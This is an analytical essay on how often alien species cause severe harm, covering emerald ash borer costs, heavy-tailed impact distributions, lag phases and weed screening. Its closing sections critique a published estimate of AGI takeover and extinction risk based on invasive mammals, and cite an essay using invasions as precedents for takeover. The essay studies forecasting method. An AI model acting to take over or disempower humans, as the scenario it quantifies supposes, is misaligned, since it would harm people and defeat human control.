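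The 90 per cent credible interval for the total cost of borers is $1.1 billion to $1.9 billion a year. The ash borer's share would be 77 per cent at the lower limit and 45 per cent at the upper limit, so "half" is only a central estimate.

Hudgins, Koch and colleagues (2022) found much stronger concentration in a later study, *Hotspots of pest-induced US urban tree death, 2020–2050*. They modelled the spread of 57 damaging insects and the trees each would kill, so they didn't need a cost curve. They forecast that insects will kill 1.4 million street trees over those 30 years and that the ash borer will cause 90 per cent of the deaths. In the figures from Aukema and colleagues, the ash borer causes only 42 per cent of the combined cost of the three feeding groups. The two shares aren't fully comparable, because Hudgins and colleagues count only the cost of removing and replacing dead trees,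 not what towns spend on treating live ones.

The modelled figure of $850 million, which researchers still cite, may be too high. Hauer and Peterson (2017), in *Effects of emerald ash borer on municipal forestry budgets*, put the beetle's effect on municipal forestry budgets at about $280 million a year, give or take $80 million. Budgets could understate the cost if towns leave dead trees standing or pay for the work from other funds, but the modelled figure is about three times as large.

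### How much of the 3.4 per cent rests on one beetle?

A lower benchmark cost would barely change the 3.4 per cent. Aukema and colleagues repeated the calculation for five kinds of cost, from federal spending ($38 million a year for the ash borer) to local government spending ($850 million). The chance of a match stayed between 3.3 and 3.5 per cent. The result depends mainly on how many species fall in each class, and only one of the 71 borers is in the high class.

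A calculation without any cost curve gives a similar answer. Suppose we start by treating every chance of a match from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After seeing 1 match among 71 borers, our best estimate is (1 + 1) / (71 + 2) = 2.7 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent. The interval from Aukema and colleagues is 0.43 to 7.2 per cent, so their four curves add little information about this chance.

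The ash borer's cost became the threshold because it was the highest of the 71 borers, but both calculations also treat it as if it had been set in advance. If the next borer comes from the same pool as the earlier ones, each of the 72 is equally likely to be the worst, so the newcomer has a 1/72 chance, or 1.4 per cent, of setting a new record. That is well inside the published interval but less than half the central estimate.

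The next borer may come from a different pool of species than past ones, though. Borers now arrive mostly in wooden crates and pallets, and they made up 56 per cent of the forest insects detected between 1980 and 2006, compared with under 11 per cent before 1930. If the new trade routes bring more harmful species, the true chance of major harm is higher than the past rate.

### The 32 per cent forecast

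The 32 per cent chance of another borer as costly as the ash borer within ten years depends on how many borers arrive, as well as on the 3.4 per cent for each one. If each has the same chance *p* and *n* arrive, the chance of at least one match is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For eleven arrivals, the probability of at least one is 32 per cent if *p* is 3.4 per cent and 14 per cent if *p* is 1.4 per cent. The limits of the published interval give 5 and 56 per cent. Aukema and colleagues add that international rules on treating wood packaging could reduce the number of arrivals.

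Hudgins and colleagues, writing in 2022, a year after the ten-year period ended, describe no new borer as destructive as the ash borer. They treat an Asian borer that attacks oaks and maples as a future danger. They also warn about the polyphagous shot hole borer, which is established in California and attacks the same trees, but they give no cost for it.

This is a weak test of the forecast. Hudgins and colleagues took their 57 species from the earlier list and left out any that had been in the country for less than five years, so a recent arrival would not appear in their model. Even if no such borer arrived, that outcome had a 68 per cent chance under the published forecast and an 86 per cent chance under the lower estimate, so one decade without an arrival hardly helps distinguish between them.

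### Why a few species do so much more harm

In 1999, Parker and co-workers proposed that the total impact of an alien species is the product of three things:

impact = range × abundance × effect per individual

Range is the area the species occupies, and abundance is its density there. The effect can also be measured per kilogram or per hectare, as long as the units match.

Multiplying the factors widens the differences between species. Imagine eight species, one for each combination of low (1) and high (10) values of the three factors. One species has an impact of 1, three have 10, three have 100 and one has 1,000. The last species, which is high on every factor, causes 75 per cent of the total harm. If impact were the sum of the factors instead, that species would account for 30 out of a total of 132, or 23 per cent.

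The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. Sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve, so products tend towards a log-normal distribution. Three factors are too few to guarantee this, and the approximation is worst in the tail. But each factor is itself partly a product. For example, the number of beetles in a town depends on how many eggs each female lays, what fraction survive and how many generations have passed.

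Suppose that each factor is log-normal with a σ of 1.5 and that the three are independent. On each factor, about two-thirds of species then lie between 4.5 times below the median and 4.5 times above it. The variances of the logarithms add up:

σ² = 3 × 1.5² = 6.75, so σ ≈ 2.6

mean / median = e^(6.75/2) ≈ 29

The share of harm from the worst species grows with each factor:

| Factors that vary | Mean / median | Harm from the worst 10% of species | Harm from the worst 1% |
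|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.1 | 59% | 20% |
| Two | 9.5 | 80% | 42% |
| Three | 29 | 91% | 61% |

With all three factors included, the less harmful half of the species causes only 0.5 per cent of the harm. Fewer than one species in ten does more harm than the mean. A species at ten times the median on all three factors does a thousand times the median harm, so harm can be this concentrated even if no species is extreme on any one factor.

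The σ of 1.5 is illustrative, not measured. The result also depends on whether the factors vary independently. If the logarithms of each pair of factors have a correlation of 0.3, so that widespread species also tend to be abundant and harmful, the worst 1 per cent of species cause 83 per cent of the harm. If the correlations are −0.3, they cause 25 per cent.

### What happens when harm doesn't rise in proportion

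The simple formula assumes that doubling a species' range doubles its impact. Latombe, Catford and colleagues (2022), in *GIRAE*, relax this by adding exponents:

impact = range^α × abundance^β × effect per unit

Each extra hectare or individual adds less harm than the last if the exponent is below 1, and more if the exponent is above 1, as when a species does little damage until it becomes common.

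A test of the method used data on what a South African programme spent to control 18 kinds of alien plant across nine types of vegetation, such as savanna and desert. The exponent for range was about 0.7, so treating ten times the area cost about five times as much. If harm followed the same rule, the worst 1 per cent of species in the three-factor example would cause 52 per cent of the harm instead of 61 per cent.

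Abundance had almost no detectable effect on spending. If abundance also had no effect on harm, only two factors would vary and the tail would be even thinner. But Latombe and colleagues had only rough abundance records, in five grades from "rare" to "very abundant", and didn't know which sites the programme had chosen to treat.

Spending per unit of plant differed by five orders of magnitude, and was lowest for a cactus in the savanna and highest for mesquite trees in the same habitat. A σ of 1.5 would normally produce a much narrower spread among the 33 combinations of plant and vegetation in the data. The wider spread would make the tail heavier, but Latombe and colleagues caution that spending doesn't measure harm. Managers often set budgets in advance, and the South African programme also exists to create jobs.

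### Do real species vary this much?

*Nine Lessons about Aquatic Invasive Species from the North Temperate Lakes* describes it as a core tenet of ecology that most species at a given site are scarce and only a handful are abundant. Ecologists have plenty of evidence for this pattern, which they usually describe as right-skewed or log-normal. That evidence comes mostly from communities of native species, so it doesn't directly show how much alien species differ from each other.

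Abundance is similarly uneven within a single species. Hansen, Vander Zanden and colleagues (2013), in *Commonly Rare and Rarely Common*, compared 24,033 abundance records for 17 invasive and 104 native aquatic species. Every species was scarce at most of its sites and abundant at a few. Invasive species averaged 6 per cent of the highest abundance recorded in their group, and native species averaged 2 per cent.

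A species can be very harmful in one lake and barely noticeable in the next. In an example from Hansen and colleagues, one invasive crayfish species has negative effects once traps catch at least nine animals each. Invasive crayfish reach that density at about 17 per cent of sites, and native crayfish at less than 1 per cent. The true share for invaders may be lower, because researchers collect less data on invaders that stay scarce.

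The effect per individual is the hardest factor to measure, according to the National Academies' *Predicting Invasions of Nonindigenous Plants and Plant Pests* (2002). Yet it can matter more than range, and among the forest insects compared here it better explains the extreme case, the ash borer. In the forecast from Hudgins and colleagues, the San Jose scale, a sap-feeding insect, reaches the most street trees (7.3 million), followed by the Japanese beetle (6.7 million), but both kill far fewer trees than the ash borer. *Identification of potential insect ecological interactions using a metabarcoding approach* reports that the ash borer often kills more than 99 per cent of ash trees within 6 to 10 years of reaching them.

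Clarke and McGeoch found that insects established in more countries tend to have more severe worst effects on native species. The odds that an insect's worst effect falls in a higher grade rise by 3 per cent with each additional country (95 per cent confidence interval 1 to 5 per cent). Over 30 additional countries, the odds multiply by 1.03³⁰ ≈ 2.4.

Clarke and McGeoch offer three explanations. A widespread insect has more chances to meet a vulnerable native species. Some traits may make an insect both good at spreading and harmful. Or researchers may pay more attention to well-known, widespread insects. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and only the second implies that range and effect per individual rise together, which would make the tail heavier than in the example with independent factors.

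The link also has exceptions. The fly *Philornis downsi* has alien populations only in Brazil and the Galápagos. Its larvae parasitize nestling birds, and Clarke and McGeoch hold them largely responsible for the decline of several bird species found only in the Galápagos. A small range limits a species' total impact, but the species can still do major harm to native species within that range.

### Why a few dozen species cannot settle the shape of the tail

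In the three-factor example, the worst 1 per cent of species cause 61 per cent of the harm. A random sample of 71 species, the size of the borer list, would have a 49 per cent chance (0.99⁷¹) of including none of them. Most samples that missed them would understate the mean.

Even if a sample includes one or two extreme species, it can't show how the tail continues beyond them. The table below compares the log-normal curve from the example with a power law that matches it at two points, the worst 1 in 10 species and the worst 1 in 100. Harm is in multiples of the median.

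| How rare the species is | Log-normal | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 28 | 28 |
| 1 in 100 | 420 | 420 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,100 | 6,400 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16,000 | 96,000 |

With 71 species, we would expect fewer than one to fall beyond the second row. The curves differ by a factor of two in the third row and six in the fourth, where there are no data. The average also depends heavily on which curve is used, because this power law has no finite mean.

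The standard way to compare such curves is a likelihood ratio test, which Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) describe in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*. For each data point, the test subtracts the logarithm of the probability density under the second curve from the logarithm of the density under the first, then adds up the differences. A positive total means the first curve fits better, and a negative total means the second does. The test also estimates the probability of getting a total at least this far from zero by chance if the two curves were equally good. If that probability is high, we can't tell from the data which curve is better.

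Log-normals and power laws are often hard to tell apart, particularly when the data cover only part of the range (*The Effect of Limited Sample Sizes on the Accuracy*, 2016). *Are human interactivity times lognormal?* (2016) found clear evidence for a power law in the times between people adding friends, but it had over seven million data points. Only about 37,000 alien species have established anywhere, and most have no recorded cost.

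The problem is worse for the forest insects, because Aukema and colleagues had only the number of species in each of three cost classes, not a cost for each species. A log-normal and a Weibull curve can both match the borer counts exactly, with 56 of 71 species below $1,500 and one at or above $850 million. Both give a 1.4 per cent chance that a new species will cost at least as much as the ash borer. But the mean cost per species is about $40 billion a year under the Weibull curve and more than $10 quintillion under the log-normal.

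Neither mean is believable. Aukema and colleagues' total averages about $24 million per borer, so their method must have limited the influence of the far tail. Limiting the tail's influence is reasonable for the 71 established borers, because none of the others has cost more than the ash borer. It would not be safe for a new arrival, which could do more damage than any of them.

Averaging over four curves helps only if at least one of them has roughly the right tail. Three of the curves, the gamma, Weibull and log-normal, have thinner tails than a power law. The fourth is a "power function", which in statistics handbooks usually means a curve with a fixed maximum. If Aukema and colleagues meant that, none of their curves allowed for a power-law tail. They found that the choice of the $1,500 boundary made little difference to their results, but that boundary separates low-cost species from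 moderately costly ones, so this is only weak evidence about the far tail.

Estimating the worst case from biology avoids some of this guesswork. Hudgins and colleagues considered a hypothetical borer as deadly to oaks and maples as the ash borer is to ashes. Using their maps of street trees and their model of how forest pests spread, they estimated that it could kill 6.1 million street trees and cost $4.9 billion over 30 years. That is about seven times their forecast for all 57 existing pests combined.

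## How do time lags and control efforts change the measured rate?

A count made today misses established species that will start doing harm later. If harm appears after a delay averaging 50 years, and species arrived evenly over the past century, a measured rate of 10 per cent corresponds to an eventual rate of about 17.6 per cent. Control efforts also lower the measured rate, because people keep some dangerous species out and kill others before they do much damage. But some of the recorded harm has since faded.

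### Lag phases in plants

Many alien plants stay scarce for years, in what biologists call a lag phase, before they start to spread quickly. *Invading plants remain undetected in a lag phase* (Robeck, Essl and colleagues, 2024) examined 3,505 established plant species across nine regions for such lags. Some species had established in several regions, which gave 5,711 separate histories.

They found a lag in 35 per cent of these histories, and the lags averaged 40 years. The longest was 320 years, for the sycamore in Britain, where botanists first recorded it in 1613.

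Robeck and colleagues used dried herbarium specimens, which are labelled with the date and place of collection. For each plant, they modelled how many specimens botanists collected each year, adjusting for changes in total collecting. They counted a lag if the trend had a clear turning point followed by growth. Some earlier studies had mistaken the slow start of an ordinary growth curve for a lag, and Robeck and colleagues conclude that lags are less common than biologists had claimed.

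The 35 per cent could still be too low, because this method detects a lag only after it has ended. A plant that is still scarce has no turning point yet, so it counts as having no lag. The study also required at least 15 specimens per history, which excludes the scarcest plants.

The study measured how plants spread, not the damage they caused, although UC Davis' press release about it, *Invasive plant time bombs*, describes plants that lie dormant and then wreak "ecological havoc". Ribwort plantain, for example, had a 177-year lag in the United States before it spread rapidly, but that figure doesn't show whether it caused harm afterwards.

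Lags often seem to end when a plant reaches a better climate. Robeck and colleagues compared the climates that 553 plants occupied during and after their lags, and found a significant shift for 81 per cent of them. Any plant that spreads will meet new climates, so they also split the histories of plants without a lag into two artificial phases, and those plants shifted less. Uneven collecting could still explain part of the difference. But if climate is the main cause, a lag has no fixed length and could end when, for example, somebody carries seeds to a cooler district.

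Whether a plant species has a lag can also vary by region. Of 1,292 species that had established in more than one region, 12 per cent had a lag in all of them, 58 per cent in only some, and 30 per cent in none.

### How much would a delay change the rate?

Suppose the delay between a harmful species' arrival and its first harm follows an exponential distribution with an average of *d* years. The chance that a species which arrived *t* years ago has already done harm is then

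1 − e^(−*t*/*d*)

With an average delay of 50 years, that chance is 18 per cent after 10 years, 63 per cent after 50 and 86 per cent after 100. If species arrived evenly over the past *T* years, the average over all of them is

1 − (*d* / *T*) × (1 − e^(−*T*/*d*))

For *d* = 50 and *T* = 100, this gives 1 − 0.5 × (1 − e^(−2)) = 0.568. About 57 per cent of the species that will ever do harm have done so by now, so a measured rate of 10 per cent implies an eventual rate of 10 / 0.568 = 17.6 per cent.

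| Average delay | Share of eventual harm-doers already visible | Eventual rate if the measured rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 90% | 11.1% |
| 20 years | 80% | 12.5% |
| 50 years | 57% | 17.6% |
| 100 years | 37% | 27.2% |

The correction is larger when species arrived more recently. If they had all arrived in the past 50 years instead of the past 100, correcting for a 50-year delay would raise the measured 10 per cent to 27.2 per cent.

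The plant data suggest a smaller correction. If 35 per cent of the species that will do harm have an average delay of 40 years and the rest do harm at once, correcting the measured rate of 10 per cent raises it to 11.5 per cent. This estimate is probably too low, because even a plant without a lag needs some time to do damage, and researchers need more time to document it.

Adjusting the worldwide counts for a 50-year delay before harm would raise the share of established species with any recorded impact from 9.4 to 16.6 per cent, and the share that have caused a local extinction from 0.6 to about 1 per cent. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured the delay for alien species in general. But severe harm would be common only if the delay were very long or a great many species had arrived recently.

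Harm that comes later also counts for less in a cost estimate. *Temporal distribution of damages are critical determinants of the economic valuation* (2014) makes this point about forest pests. At a discount rate of 4 per cent a year, $100 million of damage in 50 years' time is worth $14 million today, so an agency using this method would pay more to stop a species that does its damage quickly.

### Sleeper populations

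Some populations stay sparse for decades and then surge. Spear, Walsh and colleagues (2021) call them sleeper populations in *The Invasion Ecology of Sleeper Populations*. These populations count as established but have negligible effects until a change in the environment sets off an outbreak.

The best-known case of a time lag is the spiny water flea in Lake Mendota, Wisconsin. This small predatory crustacean had lived in the lake for at least a decade when its numbers surged in 2009. Regular sampling had missed it, so researchers at first assumed it had just arrived, until they found it in older sediment cores and museum specimens. Walsh, Munoz and Vander Zanden (2016), in *Outbreak of an undetected invasive species triggered by a climate anomaly*, attribute the surge to unusual weather. According to *Nine Lessons about Aquatic Invasive Species from the North Temperate Lakes*, an exceptionally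 cool summer allowed the water flea to lay a massive bank of eggs, which has kept its numbers high since.

The water flea then ate most of the lake's *Daphnia*, tiny grazers that keep the water clear by eating algae. Their biomass fell by more than 90 per cent, and the water's clarity fell by about a metre. Restoring it would require cutting the phosphorus that runs into the lake by 70 per cent, at a cost of $86.5 million to $163 million. Anyone assessing the species in Lake Mendota in 2008 would probably not have found it, and would have seen no harm if they had.

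The spiny water flea may have lived in North America for decades before biologists first noticed it there in 1982. In *Rewriting the history of the invasive spiny water flea in North America*, Kontou, Ascough and colleagues (2026) found its spines in sediment from seven Ontario lakes, in layers going back at least to the late nineteenth century. In one lake, they found its DNA in a layer from about 1867 to 1905. Radiocarbon dating of the spines is less precise and shows only that the oldest sample formed before the mid-1950s. The earlier dates depend on the age of the surrounding mud, which showed no signs of mixing.

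Kontou and colleagues can't rule out that the water flea reached North America naturally, thousands of years ago. If it did, it isn't an alien species there, and its damage in Lake Mendota doesn't belong in the rate. Going unnoticed for a long time can make a species' origin uncertain, as well as its harm.

They also quote the $87–163 million as a cost "per lake", although it comes from Lake Mendota alone. *Nine Lessons* reports that the water flea's numbers have stayed low or moderate in other lakes, mostly without a notable effect on water clarity.

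Most sleeper populations may never surge. In *Study*, a Center for Limnology news article about research by Spear and colleagues, one of the researchers says that many of these populations will stay small and never do ecological harm. To estimate future harm, we need to know what share of them surge, and we can't get that from a list of striking outbreaks.

Populations that cause no obvious harm are easy to miss. Wisconsin's official records listed at least one of six common aquatic invaders in 8 per cent of the state's lakes, but a randomised survey put the figure at 39 per cent. The undetected populations could lead to more outbreaks later. But they also add to the total number of invasions, so if most of them are harmless, the share of invasions that do damage is lower than it looks.

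### Invasion debt

Species may keep establishing and spreading for decades after trade introduces them. Essl, Dullinger and colleagues (2011) call this delayed effect an invasion debt. In *Socioeconomic legacy yields an invasion debt*, they studied ten groups of organisms, from mosses to mammals, in 28 European countries. The number of established alien species in each country was more closely related to its economic activity in 1900 than in 2000, even though most introductions happened after 1950.

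The economic indicators were population density, income per person and exports as a share of the economy, according to UFZ's *Globalisation burdens future generations with biological invasions* (2010). Birds and insects, which disperse well, followed recent economic activity more closely than other groups. The researchers infer that alien species will keep increasing for decades even if countries reduce new introductions.

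The evidence is indirect, because countries that were rich and crowded in 1900 may differ from others in ways that also affect alien species today, such as how much land their people disturbed or how long their biologists have kept records. *Capacity of countries to reduce biological invasions* supports the idea of a delay, since past trade and quality of government explained recent numbers of alien species better than recent values did. But its data on both factors go back only to 1996, so it can't test for a delay of a century.

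Essl and colleagues counted established species whether or not they did any damage, so invasion debt doesn't directly change the share that do harm. The measured share does fall when many species arrive at once, because harm takes time to appear. For example, a country might have 100 established species, 10 of them harmful, and gain another 100, of which 10 will eventually do harm but none has yet. Its measured rate would drop from 10 to 5 per cent, even though the new species are as dangerous as the old ones.

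For this reason, *The impacts of biological invasions* criticises classifying alien species by their current impact. In *Dark invasions as cryptic components of biological invasions*, Sun, Everts and colleagues argue more broadly that official lists understate the risk from species whose spread or effects have yet to appear. Their argument is a good reason not to treat an unlisted species as safe, but it doesn't show how many unlisted species are dangerous.

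### Invaders that decline

Some invasive populations decline without control efforts. The spiny water flea reached Trout Lake, also in Wisconsin, in 2014 and made the water cloudier. Its population has since collapsed, and *Nine Lessons* reports that the effect on the water appears to have reversed.

In a boom–bust pattern, a population surges and then crashes to much lower numbers. *Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs* proposes that this can happen when a new predator eats its prey faster than the prey can recover. The predator's growth then stalls, and returning competitors may reduce its numbers further. Native species can also adapt. *Rapid evolution mitigates the ecological consequences of an invasive species* reports that rapid evolution has reduced some of the water flea's harm in Wisconsin lakes.

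It is largely unknown how often invasive populations crash. Oro and Tirabassi (2026), in *Stochastic colonization, transient and boom–bust dynamics shape invasions by native taxa*, attribute this to a shortage of good data, and their own study covers native waterbirds. The size of this correction is therefore a guess. If a fifth of harmful species did only temporary harm, the 17.6 per cent in the worked example would fall to about 14 per cent.

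The counts of severe harm don't make this correction, because an invasive species keeps its worst EICAT grade even after its population crashes. Keeping the grade makes sense for extinctions, which are permanent, but less sense for damage like cloudy water, which can clear after the invader declines. A forecaster interested in lasting harm should treat the two differently.

### A rate under human response

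The recorded rate also depends on what people do about invaders. Quarantine and border inspection keep species from establishing. Eradication removes a whole population, ideally before it does damage. Biological control keeps an invader's numbers down with a natural enemy, such as an insect that eats it.

Suppose 1,000 species would establish in a country if nobody intervened, and 20 of them (2 per cent) would do severe harm. Inspectors keep out 200 species, including 10 of the harmful ones. Of the 800 that establish, 10 (1.25 per cent) would do severe harm. Field crews then eradicate five of those 10 before they do so, which leaves 5 out of 795, or 0.6 per cent. A forecaster who saw only the final count would estimate a rate of severe harm less than a third of what it would be without intervention.

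Eradication works well against mammals and other vertebrates on islands. In *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication as a key island restoration tool*, Spatz and colleagues (2022) compiled 1,550 attempts on 998 islands and found that 88 per cent succeeded. A cleared population can't easily return to these small, isolated islands, so the success rate would be far lower for an insect on a continent.

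Control efforts failed to contain the emerald ash borer. US officials identified the beetle in Michigan in 2002 and restricted the movement of ash wood out of infested areas, but it had reached 35 states by the time the Department of Agriculture ended the federal quarantine in January 2021. The restrictions may still have slowed its spread, in which case its recorded costs are lower than they would have been without them.

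Biological control can fail in a worse way, as it did with the rosy predator snail. Even ordinary control can do more damage than the invader, and *Nine Lessons* lists this possibility among its conclusions.

Control probably affects economic costs more than the count of species that have caused extinctions. Most island control campaigns target animals like rats and cats, which had already eliminated native species elsewhere. Clearing rats from another island prevents harm there, but rats still count as a severe species. Control keeps a species off that list only if it stops the species everywhere before its first severe effect. Those cases are hard to count because a successful early response leaves little evidence of how bad the invasion would have been.

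### Can inspectors pick out the severe invaders beforehand?

Screening can identify many future weeds, but it also flags many harmless plants. Australia assesses proposed plant imports with 49 questions about climate, biology and whether the plant is a weed elsewhere. It admits plants with low scores, bars those with high scores, and evaluates the rest further.

*Consistent accuracy of the Australian weed risk assessment system across varied geographies* (Gordon and colleagues, 2008) compared tests of this system from several parts of the world. On average, the system rejected about 90 per cent of major invaders and accepted about 70 per cent of plants that had not become invasive. It rejected the other 30 per cent or held them for further evaluation.

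The value of a warning depends on how many plants are harmful, as well as on the system's accuracy. The table covers 1,000 hypothetical plants that would establish if admitted. The system flags 90 per cent of the harmful ones and 30 per cent of the rest.

| Share of plants that would do harm | Harmful plants flagged | Harmless plants flagged | Chance that a flagged plant is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
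| 10% | 90 | 270 | 25% |
| 5.5% (plants with a documented impact) | 50 | 284 | 15% |
| 0.6% (severe ecological harm, all groups) | 5 | 298 | 2% |

In the bottom row, the system would flag five of the six severe invaders, along with about 55 harmless plants for each severe one. Even if it flagged only 10 per cent of the harmless plants, just 5 per cent of the flagged plants would be severe invaders. The bottom row is also optimistic, because the tests measured how well the system recognises major invaders, not the few that eliminate native species.

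False alarms may be worth accepting. If refusing a harmless plant costs nurseries and farmers $1 million on average, refusing 55 of them costs $55 million. Stopping one invader that would do $1 billion of damage easily justifies that cost, but not if the worst likely outcome is a few million dollars of weeding.

Some plants counted as harmless in the tests may be in a lag phase, so a few of the apparent false alarms could turn out to be correct. Lags also make screening harder, because a plant that is still in its lag everywhere it has been introduced has no history as a weed. Mohsen Mesgaran, who worked on the 2024 lag study, says in a press release republished by SciTechDaily that most models used for risk assessment don't account for this dormant phase.

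## How have invasive species been used to estimate the risk from misaligned AI?

Most writers on AI risk who mention invasive species use them as an illustration. Only one published estimate appears to use invasion data as a numerical input. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Zach Freitas-Groff, 2023) combines figures for invasive mammals with much larger figures for the extinctions humans have caused. Depending on the kind of average used, the result is a 6.69 or 0.524 per cent chance that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI) causes human extinction within fifty years. The invasive mammals affect the higher estimate almost entirely by reducing the weight of the human cases in the average.

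### Why forecasters want a reference class

Superhuman AI has never caused human extinction, so forecasters have no past frequency to estimate the risk from. Some start instead from a reference class of similar events. Freitas-Groff cites Kahneman and Lovallo, who argued in 1993 that forecasts based on similar past cases are usually more realistic than forecasts based on the details of the current case. He also cites Tetlock and Gardner's finding that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust it. People are especially bad at judging probabilities close to zero, and a base rate can at least help them judge whether a risk is nearer to 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000.

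### What Freitas-Groff counted

His main reference class, "relatively superintelligent species", includes humans and invasive mammals. He argues that invasive mammals belong even if they aren't cleverer than the native animals, because they suddenly bring new capabilities to an ecosystem. He uses the share of existing species that a newcomer eliminates as a starting estimate of the chance that AGI eliminates humanity.

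| Newcomer | Species or genera at risk | Share eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Genera of megafauna (very large animals such as mammoths) | 67% |
| Humans | Species of megafauna | 50% |
| Humans | Large and medium-sized mammals | 34% |
| Humans | All mammals, projected over the next 100 years | 16% |
| One introduced mammal predator | Birds | 0.58% |
| One introduced mammal herbivore | Birds | 0 |
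| One invasive mammal | Projected eventual extinctions | 0.31% |

The two bird figures come from the island comparison by Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues, and the last row draws partly on the predator study by Doherty and colleagues. Goats are among the most frequent causes of local extinctions, so the zero probably means only that the island data showed no increase in bird extinctions.

Humans may be a misleading example, because other intelligent animals haven't caused mass extinctions. Freitas-Groff allows for this by dividing the human figures by the number of comparable species or genera. There are eight species of great ape, so the 50 per cent figure for megafauna becomes 6.25 per cent per species. Dividing by the roughly 450 primate species instead gives 0.11 per cent. He keeps both the divided and undivided figures, which makes 17 inputs in all, 14 of them based on humans.

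### Converting the figures to ten and fifty years

Humans took thousands of years to eliminate the megafauna, but an AI system might act much faster. Freitas-Groff makes the conversion in two ways and combines them.

In the first, AI moves at the speed of a biological species. He rounds the human effect to zero over both ten and fifty years. For invasive mammals, he assumes a constant rate of extinction over 200 years, so a twentieth of the effect occurs in the first ten years and a quarter in the first fifty.

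In the second, the pace depends on the amount of computation. He estimates how many computations human brains had performed by the time the megafauna died out, then uses a forecast of computing power to estimate the chance that AI could perform as many within ten years. That chance is 24.7 per cent, so he multiplies the megafauna figures by 0.247 for the ten-year estimate and by 1 for the fifty-year estimate. Invasive mammals have needed far less computation, so he counts their full effect in both periods.

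| Input | Ten years, biological speed | Ten years, computation | Fifty years, biological speed | Fifty years, computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna species lost to humans | 0 | 12.4% | 0 | 50% |
| Birds lost per mammal predator | 0.03% | 0.58% | 0.15% | 0.58% |
| Projected losses per invasive mammal | 0.02% | 0.31% | 0.08% | 0.31% |

Averaging all the inputs gives 1.64 per cent for ten years and 6.69 per cent for fifty. Using a geometric mean instead gives 0.102 and 0.524 per cent. His detailed section on species has different fifty-year figures, 8.24 and 0.907 per cent, perhaps because he revised the spreadsheet but not all of the text.

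The weights don't quite match his description either. He says he gives each method half the weight. Biological speed contributes almost nothing over fifty years, so the fifty-year average should be about half the all-time average of 8.91 per cent, or about 4.5 per cent. Instead it is 6.69 per cent, which is three-quarters of the all-time average.

### Which inputs drive the result?

If all 17 inputs for all time get equal weight, the four undivided human figures account for 82 per cent of the arithmetic mean, and the three figures for invasive mammals account for 0.4 per cent. That mean is 11.9 per cent, fairly close to Freitas-Groff's weighted results of 8.91 and 11.0 per cent.

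Doubling the invasive mammals' figures would raise the mean by only 0.05 percentage points. Removing them would raise it to 14.4 per cent, because they lower the average as three zeros would. The estimate would be 0.3 per cent using only the invasive mammals and 42 per cent using only the undivided human figures. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that relying more on what humans did to other animals raises the estimate of AI risk.

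The choice of mean matters about as much. He takes the geometric mean of the odds, where a probability *p* has odds of *p* / (1 − *p*). Inputs of 50 and 0.3 per cent have odds of 1 and 0.003, and the square root of their product is about 0.055, which is a probability of 5.2 per cent. The arithmetic mean of the same inputs is 25 per cent.

A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaces each zero with the next smallest value. The choice of replacement affects the fifty-year figure because every human input is zero at biological speed. If the inputs have equal weight and computation gets three-quarters of the total, about a quarter of the weight falls on zeros. Using a replacement value a hundred times smaller would then cut the geometric mean to less than a third.

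If the true risk is either 50 or 0.3 per cent, and each is equally likely, the overall chance of extinction is the arithmetic mean, about 25 per cent. The geometric mean makes more sense when the inputs are noisy estimates of one quantity. The loss of mammoths to humans and the loss of island birds to rats are separate quantities, so the arithmetic mean fits better here. But the result depends heavily on how likely the human case is to be the right comparison, which can't be determined from the data.

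Forecasters have had the same argument about other AI estimates. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates argues that "means are misleading" when uncertainty about conditional probabilities spans several orders of magnitude, and prefers to show the whole distribution. In the comments, he defends the geometric mean of odds as a default but accepts there is a reasonable case for simple means.

Freitas-Groff also pools the species with other reference classes, to which he gives less weight:

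| Reference class | Arithmetic mean, fifty years | Geometric mean, fifty years |
|---|---|---|
| Relatively superintelligent species | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Earlier inventions that might have seemed threatening | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Serious defects in consumer products | 2.29% | 0.065% |
| Incidents involving existing AI systems | 0.07% | 0.14% |
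| All classes pooled | 3.75% | 0.032% |

The pooled figures differ by a factor of more than 100. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and non-academic, and invites readers to try other weights. He says in the comments on *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* that his own estimates of AI risk are higher than these starting figures.

### Victims per invader and harmful invaders

The 0.58 per cent is the added chance that a particular bird species dies out when one more mammal predator arrives, not the share of predators that eliminate any bird species. On an island with 20 bird species, the average predator therefore eliminates 0.12 of a species. That average could arise if 12 per cent of predators eliminated one species each and the rest eliminated none, or if 0.58 per cent eliminated all 20. Harmful predators are 20 times as common in the first case.

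The gap can be much wider. On the invented island, 2.5 per cent of the 200 alien species did severe harm. The aliens caused 12 extinctions among 1,000 native species, which averages 0.006 per cent for each pairing of an alien with a native, about 400 times lower than the share that did severe harm.

Freitas-Groff's measure is reasonable if humanity corresponds to one particular native species and the question is whether that species survives. It doesn't measure how often a newcomer severely harms something. The share of established alien species known to have caused a local extinction, 0.6 per cent, is an estimate of that separate rate, so it would be a mistake to include it in his average.

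He also limits the invaders to animals because they seem more similar to AI, research on them is available, and he finds them easier to understand. All three of his figures for invasive species are for mammals, and vertebrates cause far more local extinctions per species than plants do. Yet a plant or a fungus can also bring a new capability to an ecosystem, which is his reason for including invasive species. Adding plants would lower the typical harm per invader. Adding pathogens might not change it much, but would bring in a few extreme cases like the chytrid fungus.

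### Illustrations and newer models

Other writers use invasions to illustrate a danger. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a LessWrong essay from January 2026, collects historical examples for thirteen risks from artificial superintelligence. For the risk of takeover by a more capable agent, it lists rabbits in Australia, the brown tree snake on Guam and rats on oceanic islands, alongside human examples such as the European division of Africa. These cases show that a small introduction can lead to widespread extinction. But the essay selects precedents that caused serious harm, so it can't show how often introductions cause such harm.

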